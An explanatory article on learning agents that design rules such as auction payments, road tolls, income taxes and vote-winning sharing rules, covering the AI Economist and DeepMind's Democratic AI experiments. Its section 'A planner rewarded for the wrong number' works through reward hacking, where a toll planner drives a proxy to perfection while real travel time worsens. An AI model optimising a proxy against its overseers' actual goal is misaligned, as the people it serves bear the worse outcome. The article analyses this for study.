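# Using learning agents to design institutions and incentives so that social outcomes match human values

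## How a learning agent can set the rules for other people

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules under which self-interested people will produce the outcome society wants. The designer starts from that outcome and works back to the rules. These might be a government's tax brackets, a road authority's tolls, or an auction house's method for deciding who wins and what the winner pays. Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism. It turns people's actions or reports into outcomes such as payments, shares, routes or visibility.

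Economists have mostly designed such rules by hand, with equations. More recently, researchers have given part of the job to a learning agent, a program that tries out rules, measures how people or simulated people respond, and adjusts the rules to raise some number, such as average income or votes won. The agent is the planner, those who act under its rules are the participants, and the number is the planner's objective. Whether the planner does any good depends on how participants actually respond and whether the objective matches what people value, and both can go wrong even in a case as simple as two roads and one toll.

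### Honest bidding

The usual introductory example is a sealed-bid auction, in which two buyers each submit one bid for an item without seeing the other's, and the higher bid wins. The seller wants the item to go to whoever values it more, but only the buyers know their values, and they don't have to bid truthfully. As *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) explains, what they bid depends on the payment rule. If the winner pays a price fixed in advance, buyers exaggerate their values, because a higher bid doesn't raise the price. If the winner pays their own bid, buyers understate their values.

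Suppose the item is worth 10 to a buyer and the best rival bid is 7. Under the pay-your-own-bid rule, a bid of 10 wins but gains the buyer nothing, while a bid of 8 wins and gains them 2. So buyers bid less than the item is worth to them, and they have to guess how much less. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the equilibrium for two buyers whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each bids half their value, and neither can gain by changing their bid alone.

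Suppose the winner instead pays the second-highest bid. A buyer who values the item at 10 and bids 10 wins, pays the rival's bid of 7 and gains 3. Bidding 12 gives the same result, and bidding 5 loses the item. A buyer who values the item at 5 and bids 5 doesn't win and pays nothing, while bidding 8 would win the item at a price of 7, a loss of 2. Whatever the rival does, bidding honestly is never worse than bidding another amount, because a buyer's bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do. Economists call such a rule incentive compatible. In the evenly spread case, the seller earns the same average revenue, one third, under both formats.

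The price of 7 is exactly the harm the winner's presence does to others, because without the winner, the rival would have got something they valued at 7. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends this charge to many items and bidders, and a well-chosen road toll similarly charges drivers for the congestion they impose on others.

### Why designers turned to computers

Few exact results of this kind are known beyond the simplest cases. The economist Roger Myerson worked out in 1981 how to sell one item for the highest expected revenue. Selling two items is much harder, because who gets one affects what the seller can charge for the other. According to *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (2025), only one earlier paper, from 2017, had given an optimal mechanism for a non-trivial case with several bidders and several items.

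In November 2026, *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (Okada and Mikami, 2026) solved a further case, in which the two bidders' four valuations are independent and uniformly distributed between c and c + 1. If the seller must sell both items, the revenue-maximizing auction splits them only when each bidder outbids the other on a different item by more than 1/3. Otherwise, the bidder with the higher total bid gets both. If the seller may keep the items, the solution covers only values of c from 91/15 (about 6) upwards. Okada and Mikami checked the main theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Four decades after Myerson, hand derivation has come only this far for two bidders, two items and the simplest distribution of values.

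Most institutions are harder to design than an auction. The best income tax depends on how productive people are and how they weigh leisure against consumption. Impossibility theorems limit what voting rules can achieve. People also follow habits and rules of thumb, so equations that assume perfect rationality may predict their behavior badly.

Researchers automated the design of rules in stages. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) traces automated mechanism design, in which a program computes rules tailored to the problem at hand, to 2002 work by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm. Economists also built agent-based models, simulations in which many scripted buyers, workers or firms interact. With these models they didn't need a formula for the result, but as Tacchetti and colleagues point out, the modeller typically still decided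 by hand what form the planner's policy could take. Neural networks, some trained to pick an auction's winners and payments, widened the range of rules a program could search.

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever raised the reward. Deep RL does this with a neural network. The agent needs a way to try actions and measure the results, but it doesn't need equations for the economy. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used deep RL to train both a planner that sets taxes and, at the same time, simulated workers who respond to them.

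*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as brittle, sensitive to small changes in settings, and dependent on large amounts of data and an accurate simulator. In Rawat's simulations, exact methods generally do as well or better on the problems they can solve. The case for a learning planner is therefore strongest for problems that exact methods can't solve.

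### Two roads and a toll

Drivers commute by road A or road B. Road A always takes 1 hour. Road B takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers uses it. B is never slower than A, so with no toll everyone takes B and spends an hour on the road.

That is wasteful, because if half the drivers used A, they would lose nothing and the rest would arrive in half an hour, for a mean of 0.75 hours. But any driver on A could then save half an hour by switching to B, and once everyone has switched, the saving is gone. The choice of road is a mild social dilemma, and overfishing is a more severe one. In a social dilemma, each person gains by not contributing, but everyone loses if nobody contributes.

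Now let the authority charge a toll t on B, measured in hours of driving that a driver would accept to avoid paying it, and refund the takings equally to all drivers whichever road they use. A trip on B costs x + t and a trip on A costs 1. Drivers switch until the two are equal, so for tolls between 0 and 1

x = 1 − t,

and the mean travel time is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − t + t².

With no toll this is 1 hour, and it reaches its minimum of 0.75 hours at t = 0.5. This toll equals the delay that one more driver on B causes the others there, which is the same principle as charging an auction winner for the runner-up's loss.

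Garrido-Merchán works through the same network, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, and concludes from the ratio of 1 to 0.75 that selfish choice produces a gap of this size even when everything works as designed. A toll will close the gap, but better route-finding by each driver will not.

Drivers gain from the toll because the authority refunds the money. At t = 0.5, the toll raises 0.25 per driver, so with the refund everyone bears 0.75 hours' worth of time and money, down from 1 before. If the authority kept the money, everyone would still bear 1. Mean travel time would be 0.75 hours in both cases, so a planner that measures only travel time cannot distinguish them.

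These drivers, unlike real ones, know the travel times in advance. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026), travellers learn only from their own past trips, and the results are nearly the same. If they are patient enough, total travel time without tolls is at most about a third above the minimum, and the right fixed tolls reduce it to the minimum. But to compute those tolls, the authority must know how steeply each road slows with traffic and how traffic is best split across the roads.

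A learning planner doesn't need that knowledge. Suppose the toll is 0.25. The planner tries 0.20 and 0.30 and measures mean times of 0.84 and 0.79 hours, so travel time falls at a rate of 0.5 hours per unit of toll. It then raises the toll by that rate times a step size. With a step size of 0.25, the new toll is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375. Starting from no toll, the sequence is 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375, and each step halves the distance to 0.5. Deep RL works similarly, but it adjusts thousands or millions of numbers instead of one and uses much noisier measurements.

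### The two-level problem

The general problem has the same shape. Write θ for the rules, aᵢ for the action of participant i, and a*₋ᵢ for what everyone else does. The planner

chooses θ to maximise W(θ, a*),

subject to the condition that, for every participant i,

a*ᵢ maximises uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ, θ).

W is social welfare and uᵢ is what participant i cares about. In the two-road example, θ is the toll, W is minus the mean travel time, and the condition is that no driver can do better by switching roads. Game theorists call this a leader–follower or Stackelberg problem.

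The equilibrium condition causes most of the difficulty. Thoma and colleagues give three reasons: equilibria are hard to compute, a game may have several, and they can appear or vanish as the designer changes the rules. To address this, they use a neural network already trained to predict one particular equilibrium for any game up to a certain size, and adjust the rules using its predictions. One such pipeline handles games with two to sixteen actions per player. This approach assumes that people would settle on the equilibrium the network predicts.

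A change in the rules affects welfare directly and through how participants respond. On the two roads, the direct effect is zero because a toll shortens nobody's trip until someone switches roads. A planner that measured travel times an hour after changing the toll, before drivers had switched, would wrongly conclude that tolls have no effect.

Past records mislead in a similar way. Before the toll, every record shows all drivers on B. An analyst who assumed they would stay there would expect a toll of 0.5 to raise 0.5 per driver. It raises half as much, because half the drivers leave. This is an example of the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, which holds that data from an old policy are a poor guide to a new one because people react to the change. Zheng and colleagues write that their system escapes the critique by design, since its simulated workers adapt to each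 new tax. That is true inside the simulation, but the critique concerns real people, who may react differently. Tacchetti and colleagues note that simulated data are only as good as the model's fit to behaviour.

### When both sides learn at once

In two-level learning, participants adapt to the planner's rules while the planner adapts its rules to their responses. This training is unstable because each change by one side alters the problem the other was solving. If both learn at similar speeds, the rules always suit participants' earlier behavior. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this to two pedestrians who collide because each steps aside in the same direction.

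The road example shows how badly this can go. Suppose the planner sets each day's toll equal to the delay that an extra driver on B caused the day before, which here is the previous day's x, and the drivers respond each day to the previous day's toll. On day one the toll is 0 and everyone is on B. On day two the toll is 1, but the drivers are still responding to the toll of 0 and stay on B. On day three the toll is still 1 and B is empty. On day four the toll drops to 0, but the drivers are responding to the toll of 1 and stay away. On day five the toll is still 0 and everyone is back on B. The mean travel time is 1 hour on all five days, so the learning doesn't reduce it.

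Slowing the planner down fixes this. If the planner moves the toll only a quarter of the way towards the measured harm each day, with the same late drivers, the toll runs 0, 0.25, 0.44, 0.52, 0.53 and then settles at 0.5. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result. Tolls converge to the levels that minimise total congestion if they start close enough and move towards the measured harm much more slowly than drivers change routes. This holds for a wide range of learning rules, as long as the drivers would settle down under fixed tolls. *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion, again with tolls that change more slowly than routes.

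A planner that adjusts tolls slowly can still get stuck. In a two-road example from Maheshwari and colleagues, road B is empty whenever its toll is above 1, so small changes to a higher toll don't affect mean travel time. A planner that follows the slope of mean travel time and starts at 1.5 therefore stays there permanently. Their own rule avoids this because an empty road has no harm to charge for, so the toll falls from 1.5 to 1.125 to 0.84, and drivers begin to return. But this rule requires the planner to know how steeply each road slows with traffic, which trial and error was supposed to make unnecessary.

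Deep RL systems achieve the same separation of speeds with nested training loops. Participants adapt to a fixed set of rules in the inner loop, and the planner changes the rules slowly in the outer loop, after many batches of participants have responded. Zheng and colleagues instead first trained their simulated workers under highly random taxes, so that the workers had learned to respond to a wide range of rates before the planner began to optimise. Both methods are meant to have participants responding sensibly by the time the planner measures the effect of its rules.

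### A planner rewarded for the wrong number

So far the planner's objective has been mean travel time. Suppose instead that the authority has sensors only on road B and rewards the planner for short trips there. Travel time on B is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. It equals 1 − t, so it falls as the toll t rises, and the planner, using steps of size 0.25, now keeps raising the toll until it reaches 1.

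| Step | Toll, rewarded for mean time | Mean time (hours) | Toll, rewarded for time on B | Time on B (hours) | Mean time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.766 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.754 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 0.469 | 0.751 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the first two steps the proxy works well, and the planner even reaches the best toll sooner. After that, the proxy keeps improving while mean travel time gets worse. By step 4, road B is empty, the proxy is perfect, and mean travel time is back at 1 hour. Raising a proxy in a way that lowers the outcome it was meant to represent is called reward hacking. Steps 3 and 4 fit the warning sign described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), in which the proxy score improves while independently measured performance gets worse. An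 authority with sensors only on B would have no such independent measure, so it would see only the improvement.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which a proxy must correlate with the true goal under some ordinary "base" way of acting, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true goal worse off than the base did. The planner above is not hacking if the base is no toll, because it breaks even, but it is hacking if the base is an authority that already charged 0.25. The required correlation explains why sensible people choose bad proxies. Across the modest tolls anyone had tried, shorter trips on B did go with shorter trips overall. Traffic and epidemic controllers have failed in several different ways of this kind.

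Participants can exploit badly written rules too. For example, buyers in an auction where the winner pays their own bid can bid less than the item is worth to them. Garrido-Merchán treats reward hacking and the failure of incentive compatibility as the same fault under two names. The remedy still depends on who is doing the exploiting. A second-price rule removes buyers' reason to underbid, but it doesn't correct a planner's own reward if that is wrong.

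### Three kinds of evidence

Claims that a learned mechanism works are based on tests with simulated participants, tests with paid participants in a laboratory game, or use in the field. These three kinds of evidence deserve very different degrees of trust.

A researcher can run millions of simulations, including ones of policies no government would try. But each simulation assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is how people will respond to a policy. The drivers above follow x = 1 − t only because that rule is built into the model. If real drivers responded to a toll as if it were half as large, a toll of 0.5 would leave three quarters of them on B, for a mean travel time of 0.81 hours, and the best toll would be 1. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their results to any real economy.

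Laboratory games replace the assumption with real people who play for money. Training a planner directly on people is usually too slow and expensive, so researchers often record a few hundred or thousand games, train neural networks to imitate the players, train the planner on these virtual players, and then test the result on new people. Transfer is how well a mechanism trained on simulated players works with real ones. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a circular problem in which a good mechanism requires good models of people, but people reveal how they would behave under a mechanism only once it exists. Players who know that their choices will train the planner may also try to steer it. A short, simple game with small stakes also leaves out much of what makes people resist or evade a real tax.

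Field use tests the mechanism on people who have real interests at stake and time to find its weak points. It provides the most convincing evidence, but the results are the hardest to interpret because weather, prices and rival services change along with the rules. Tacchetti and colleagues judged in 2025 that most of this research was still at the proof-of-concept stage. They noted that practitioners did not consider AI-designed social and economic mechanisms ready for real use, least of all in redistribution or public health. Companies have been less hesitant in commerce, where the field deployments of RL that Rawat reviews include recommendations, bidding and marketplace pricing.

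## Income taxes set by a learning planner in a simulated economy

The AI Economist, the tax planner that Zheng and colleagues built at Salesforce Research, is the founding example of two-level learning applied to government policy. The group posted a first version of the paper in April 2020 and published the final version in *Science Advances* in May 2022. Later projects have more agents and faster code, but Rawat still treats the AI Economist as the conceptual anchor for this kind of work. Nearly all the evidence for the planner comes from simulation. The 2020 version also includes a test with paid participants, which the 2022 version leaves out.

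An income tax is harder to design than a toll. It moves money from rich to poor, but it also makes work pay less, so there is less money to move. How much less depends on how people respond to the tax.

### Gatherers and builders

The simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, runs on a grid of 25 by 25 cells for four agents or 40 by 40 for ten. Agents move around the grid to collect wood and stone, which appear on certain cells. They trade these materials in an open market and use one unit of each to build a house. A builder earns between 10 and 30 coins per house, depending on a skill level that never changes. After training, the less skilled agents gather and sell materials while the most skilled buy materials and build, although nobody assigns them these roles.

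Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, which is the share it takes of every coin earned within that bracket. The brackets copy the US federal ones, with one coin standing for $1,000. Each rate can be any multiple of 5% from 0 to 100%, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year, the planner collects the tax and pays the revenue back in equal shares. It observes incomes, belongings and market prices, but not skill, so it can't tax skill directly.

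Each agent learns to maximise its own utility,

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L,

where C is the coins it holds, L is the labour it has done so far and η is 0.23. An extra coin adds C^(−0.23) to utility, which is 0.59 for an agent with 10 coins and 0.20 for one with 1,000. Building a house costs 2.1 units of labour. Leaving aside the effort of gathering, an agent that earns 10 coins per house gains from building another one until it holds about 885 coins. If a tax takes half of each payment, and the agent ignores its share of the refund, it stops at about 43 coins. So the agents can respond very strongly to taxes, and the strength of the response depends heavily on a number that the researchers chose.

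### Two definitions of a good outcome

Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two different objectives. One is a weighted average of the agents' utilities, with weights proportional to 1/C, so that an agent with 10 coins counts ten times as much as an agent with 100. The other is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total income of all agents, and equality is

1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini,

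where N is the number of agents. This runs from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all own the same. An invented example with four agents shows how the two objectives can disagree.

| Coins held | Total | Equality | Equality × productivity | Weighted utility, leaving out labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 140 | 200 | 0.33 | 67 | 11.4 |
| 25, 35, 45, 75 | 180 | 0.70 | 127 | 20.0 |
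| 17, 17, 17, 17 | 68 | 1 | 68 | 10.2 |

Both objectives favour the second economy, which is 10% smaller than the first but much more equal. The third economy ranks slightly above the first on equality times productivity, although three of the four agents are poorer in it, and below the first on the other objective. Equality times productivity also ignores labour, so how hard agents work for their income doesn't affect the reward of a planner trained on it. The researchers chose both proxies without asking the participants, simulated or human, which they would prefer.

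### Introducing costs and taxes in stages

Plain trial and error fails in this economy because most actions take effort and few earn coins. An agent that starts by acting at random earns little for its effort and learns to do nothing. Agents also learn to do nothing if taxes are high early in training.

Zheng and colleagues therefore made the problem harder in stages. For the first 50 million steps there were no taxes, and labour costs rose gradually to their full level. The next billion steps included taxes, with a cap on marginal rates that rose from 10% to 100%. To make the early taxes nearly random, the researchers gave the planner a large bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. About 30 million steps in, as the bonus shrank, the planner began to optimise. When the researchers reduced the randomness too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because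 it was evaluating taxes using agents that hadn't yet learned to respond to them. The planner also learned more slowly than the agents throughout, with 4 updates to its network for every 40 to theirs.

Rawat objects that this staging may select one of several possible equilibria. The paper doesn't specify which equilibrium training is supposed to reach, and by Rawat's account nobody tested whether a different starting point leads to a different one. Zheng and colleagues did repeat each setting with five or ten random seeds and measure the distance between the resulting tax schedules. The median distance was 0.15 between runs of the same setting and 0.57 between runs of different settings. Their training procedure therefore gives similar taxes each time, but a different procedure might still give different ones.

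### Beating the Saez formula

The main comparison is with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. For an economy in which everyone decides just once how much to work, the best marginal rate at income z is

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z) · e(z)).

G(z) is the value society places on an extra coin for people who earn more than z, relative to an extra coin for the average person. The term a(z) describes the income distribution and is large when few people earn more than z compared with the number who earn about z. The elasticity e(z) is the percentage by which income rises when the share that people keep rises by 1%. The formula gives a lower tax rate when people respond more strongly to taxes.

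Zheng and colleagues first tried the planner in an economy of this simple kind, with 100 agents who each choose their working hours once. The learned schedule closely matched the Saez schedule, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. This is a useful check because the planner found a known optimum without using the formula.

In Gather-Trade-Build, the learned taxes did better than the formula. On a map where agents can walk between all four quarters, the learned taxes raised weighted utility by over 8% with four agents and 2% with ten, and equality times productivity by over 12% and 8.6%. The planner also scored highest on four maps that water divides in two, although on one of them its lead over the US federal schedule on equality times productivity was not significant.

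The formula falls short because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else, which is false in this economy. If the planner raises the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled builder pays it. But the builder then buys less wood and stone, which lowers their prices and reduces the income of the two least skilled agents.

This also makes it hard to choose the elasticity. The researchers ran the economy under a range of flat taxes and estimated an elasticity of about 0.87 from the incomes. But when they tried many values in the formula, about 3 gave the highest welfare. With G = 0.4 and a = 2, for example, the formula gives a rate of 26% for an elasticity of 0.87 and 9% for an elasticity of 3, so relying on the usual estimate would make taxes far too high for this economy.

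The published comparison uses the best-performing elasticity in the Saez formula for each scenario and objective, which is more help than a real treasury would have. In the first version, Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity by regression and reported a 16% gain in equality times productivity. The stronger baseline may explain part of the drop to 12% in the published version, though other settings also changed.

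In the 2022 results, the planner beat one formula, in a kind of economy the formula was not made for, with at most ten agents. Salesforce's claim that this was a "solid indication" that AI-designed policies are more effective than traditional economic methods is therefore too strong. With four agents, a single builder is the main customer of the others, so the interaction that the formula ignores is unusually strong. The gain in weighted utility was 8% with four agents and 2% with ten. Two population sizes on maps of different sizes don't establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect a large gain in a country of millions.

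### Shifting income between years

High earners also learned to pay less tax by alternating between years of high and low income. Suppose the rate is 60% on the first 160 coins and 20% above that. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 96 each year, or 192 in total. If it earns 320 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays 96 + 32 = 128. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming and distinguish it from evasion, which their simulation rules out because agents can't hide income.

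Agents can lower their taxes by gaming the schedule only where marginal rates fall as income rises. They did this under both the learned taxes and the Saez taxes, but not under the US federal schedule, whose rates rise throughout. The learned schedule lost more revenue as gaming increased, though it still raised the most revenue overall. The planner learned to account for gaming because the agents did it during training. It could not learn to account for evasion, emigration or other responses that the simulation leaves out.

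### Whether the learned tax is regressive

Tacchetti and colleagues describe the taxes in the original study as regressive, with marginal rates above 50% at all income levels and up to 80% on lower incomes. They doubt that voters would accept them. Zheng and colleagues describe the schedule for four agents on the open map as neither progressive nor regressive. It taxes incomes between 39 and 160 coins at the highest rates, and the brackets just below and above, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510, at the lowest.

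These are almost certainly different schedules, because the planner learned a separate one for each map, population and objective. On the divided maps, for example, a planner rewarded for equality times productivity set lower rates on incomes of 204 to 510 than on incomes below 84 when the two most skilled agents lived on the side with wood, and higher rates when they lived on the other side.

Tacchetti and colleagues don't name a scenario, but their figures fit the one-step economy best. In the settings Zheng and colleagues listed in 2021, the cost of effort in that economy rises with hours to the power of 3.5, which implies an elasticity of 1/(3.5 − 1) = 0.4. If extra money for top earners counts for almost nothing and a is 2, the Saez formula then gives a top rate of 1/(1 + 0.8), or 56%. The 2020 version may have added to the confusion, because Zheng and colleagues describe the learned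 schedule in one passage as a blend of progressive and regressive rates with a high top rate, and in another as regressive with a low one. Neither description is accurate for the main four-agent result of 2022.

Even a regressive schedule can help the poor here, because everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. If the rates are 80% on the first 40 coins and 50% above that, an agent earning 20 coins pays 16 and another earning 200 pays 112. Each gets back half the total, or 64 coins, so the poorer agent ends up with 68 coins and the richer with 152. The same rates would have a very different result if the government spent the revenue on something else.

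### The test with paid participants

For the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues recruited US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Groups of four played a simplified game in five-minute rounds. Each group was due to play four rounds in random order, one each under no tax, the US federal schedule, the Saez tax and a learned tax. Participants received $5 plus a bonus that rose with their utility in the game, and earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour.

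The learned tax was a fixed schedule with two humps, which the researchers named "Camelback". They picked it from several schedules that had matched or beaten the other taxes in simulation. They did not retrain it, but they divided all the income thresholds by three because people earned much less than the simulated agents. They also removed trading, because none of the trading interfaces they tried was usable enough, and made building the only action that cost labour.

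| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds played | 57 | 68 |
| Rounds analysed | 51 | 60 |
| Groups | Re-formed between rounds | Fixed for all four rounds |
| Measure reported | Equality × productivity | Weighted utility |
| Learned tax against Saez | Similar | Significantly better |
| Learned tax against no tax | Significantly better | Significantly better |

A tax schedule from a simulation did about as well among real people as a leading economic formula, without retraining. Zheng and colleagues found this encouraging, and it is some evidence of transfer. Tacchetti and colleagues call the results "somewhat equivocal", which seems fair for several reasons.

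The learned tax did not beat Saez on equality times productivity, the planner's training objective. It did beat Saez on the other measure, in a different batch. The first batch's statistical test treated each participant as a separate data point, but everyone in a round has the same equality and productivity values, so the test probably overstates the precision. The second batch's test compared whole groups, which is sounder, but the 68 rounds make only 17 groups.

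The researchers also dropped the 14 rounds in which total income fell below 1,000 coins. They had reason to suspect bad connections and idle players. But income was part of what they were measuring, so if a tax made people give up, this rule would exclude the rounds that showed it.

The experiment's biggest omission is trading. In the simulation, the Saez formula fell short largely because taxing the builder hurt the gatherers who sold to the builder. This can't happen without trade, so the experiment couldn't test the main explanation for the planner's advantage.

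### How far the simulated workers stand in for real ones

Zheng and colleagues can avoid the Lucas critique only if real people respond like their simulated workers, who rationally maximise a single utility function. They defend this assumption by arguing that taxes involve high stakes and recur every year, so people have reason and opportunity to learn. This is plausible for people who use an accountant, but less so for people who have never worked out their marginal tax rate.

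The calibration adjusted labour costs, skills and η until simulated incomes under US federal taxes roughly matched those reported in 2018. But many combinations of skill and sensitivity to tax could produce the same incomes under one tax system and different incomes under another, so the simulated workers' sensitivity to tax would need its own check against real data.

The human test gives the only direct evidence of whether people behave like the trained agents, and their behaviour did differ. People blocked one another's access to wood and stone and sometimes trapped other players in corners, which the agents did not do. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of trading. The taxes still ranked in roughly the same order with people as with simulated agents. Zheng and colleagues also found that schedules from planners whose choices were more random transferred less well to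 people.

### The Covid-19 model and later work

The same group next applied the method to the pandemic, in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021). Tacchetti and colleagues describe a simulation that combined a standard model of infection, in which people move from susceptible to infectious to recovered, with a model of how lockdowns raise unemployment and reduce output. The simulation reproduced how governments imposed strict measures early and later relaxed them. The planner found a policy predicted to keep deaths low without too large a fall in employment. The group called the work a proof of concept and did not endorse its policies for actual use.

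Ponse, Plaat and colleagues (2025) have since rebuilt the tax economy in a simplified version, *EconoJax*, which trains 100 agents in about 13 minutes, while the original took many days. They again found realistic tax schedules and a trade-off between equality and productivity, which supports the basic behaviour of the simulation. The faster training makes it practical to test many more settings than Zheng and colleagues could.

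Rawat also reviews a 2024 project by Mi and colleagues that simulates up to 10,000 households, which both work and save, in an economy calibrated to US data. All seven learning methods produced higher welfare than two older approaches, and the households again learned to avoid tax. Rawat considers this a larger version of the same method and judges the original result "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking of taxes depends on the chosen welfare measure and on the responses that the simulation allows. *EconGym*, which introduces a testbed with 11 kinds of economic role, similarly criticizes existing simulators as limited to simplified and narrow tasks. Some newer planners, such as the one in *LLM Economist* (2025), use language models but still set tax brackets to which workers respond.

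## Sharing rules trained to win votes

The AI Economist's tax planner pursued objectives chosen by its designers. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI company, tried to leave that choice to the participants. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, people played an investment game for money under two sharing rules and then voted for the one they wanted to play under again. DeepMind's planner was rewarded for the number of votes its rule won. It trained on simulated voters before facing real ones, so the experiment also tested whether what it learned transferred to people. The experiment had several thousand participants, far more than the one Zheng and colleagues ran.

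### The investment game

Four players play ten rounds. In each round, every player receives an endowment of coins, privately decides how many to put into a common fund, and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the mechanism divides all of it among the four. One player always receives an endowment of 10 coins. The other three receive equal endowments of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group. Players get new coins every round regardless of what they did before, so selfish play does no lasting damage, unlike in a common pool that people have to replenish.

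Koster and colleagues started from three ways of dividing the fund, each backed by a tradition in political philosophy. C is the total that all players give.

- Strict egalitarian sharing pays every player 1.6 × C / 4, whatever they gave.
- Libertarian sharing pays each player 1.6 times their own contribution, so nobody gains or loses from what others do.
- Liberal egalitarian sharing divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that each player gave. The idea is that people should answer for their choices but not for their starting position.

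The libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical when all endowments are equal, but they differ when one player is richer. Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, and the three poorer players give everything they have. The table shows how many coins the rich player and each poor player have at the end of the round, including any coins they kept.

| Rich player gives | Strict egalitarian (rich / each poor) | Libertarian (rich / each poor) | Liberal egalitarian (rich / each poor) |
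|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 / 6.4 | 16 / 3.2 | 6.4 / 6.4 |
| 5 | 9.4 / 4.4 | 13 / 3.2 | 7.5 / 5.0 |
| 0 | 12.4 / 2.4 | 10 / 3.2 | 10 / 3.2 |

Under liberal egalitarian sharing, if all four players give their full endowment, including the rich player's 10 coins, the fund reaches 25.6 and each player receives 6.4. If the rich player gives only 5, the fund is 17.6, and they receive 0.5/3.5 of it, or about 2.5 coins, on top of the 5 they kept. If they give nothing, they keep 10, so a rich player who cares only about money will give nothing. The poor players still have a reason to give, because a poor player who puts in 2 coins gets back 3.2. Under strict egalitarian sharing, nobody has a reason to give, since each coin returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it.

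Koster and colleagues measured how 756 people played under these rules. Contributions fell over the ten rounds under strict egalitarian sharing, and the rich player's contributions rose under libertarian sharing. Under liberal egalitarian sharing, the poorer players quickly learned to give. The rich player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the other players were poorer.

A planner that wants votes has a reason to take from the rich player, because three of the four voters are poor. But most of the money comes from the rich player, who can stop giving. In the example, the planner would have to pay a selfish rich player at least 10 of the 25.6 coins to make full giving worthwhile. That would leave 5.2 for each of the others, compared with the 3.2 they get if the rich player stops giving.

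### Virtual players and virtual votes

To build the virtual players, the team collected about 4,800 ten-round games from pilot studies, played under a variety of rules and endowments. They trained a neural network on these games to predict how many coins a person would give in the next round, based on everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts and the history of the game so far. Each virtual player is a copy of this network. The team tuned the network by checking its predictions against the play of 384 new people.

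The virtual players' votes come from a fixed formula. A virtual player votes for rule A over rule B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B))),

where R_A is everything the player received from the fund under rule A, divided by the player's endowment. Suppose rule A pays a player one coin more than rule B over the whole game. For a player with an endowment of 2, R is higher by 0.5 and the probability of a vote for A is 67%. For a player with 10, R is higher by only 0.1 and the probability is 53%. Poor players' votes are therefore cheaper to win, so the formula itself pushes the planner towards paying people relative to what they started with.

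R also leaves out the coins that players keep. In the example above, a rich player who gives everything and ends the round with 6.4 coins adds 0.64 to R, and one who gives nothing and ends with 10 adds 0. The first outcome scores higher, although it leaves the player with 3.6 fewer coins.

Koster and colleagues chose the formula because payout relative to endowment best predicted how people voted in the pilot studies. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), reports that in the main experiments it was also the only measure that predicted votes whichever rival sharing rule was on the ballot. But absolute payout had a stronger statistical link to votes when the rival was libertarian or liberal egalitarian sharing. The formula is thus a reasonable but imperfect proxy for votes, and only real elections could show how much the error mattered.

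The planner is a neural network that takes in the current round's endowments and contributions and outputs four shares that add up to 1. During training it competed against liberal egalitarian sharing, which had won a simulated tournament among nine blends of the sharing principles. At each of 10,000 updates, virtual players played 512 games under the planner's rule and 512 under the rival rule, the formula produced the votes, and the training algorithm adjusted the network to win more of them. The team then tested the result on new people, added their games to the data, retrained the virtual players and repeated the cycle until they had a final rule.

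### The elections

In the test, groups first played ten rounds with an equal split, then ten under "referee A" and ten under "referee B". One referee was the learned rule, but players did not know what either referee was. Each player then voted for the referee they wanted for four more paid rounds. A referee's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so no player could gain by voting for the one they liked less.

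The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against strict egalitarian sharing, 60.8% against libertarian sharing and 54.5% against liberal egalitarian sharing. It also won 57.2% against a second planner that the team trained the same way, but on simulated rational players. The preprint also breaks the results down by endowment, which is more informative than the totals.

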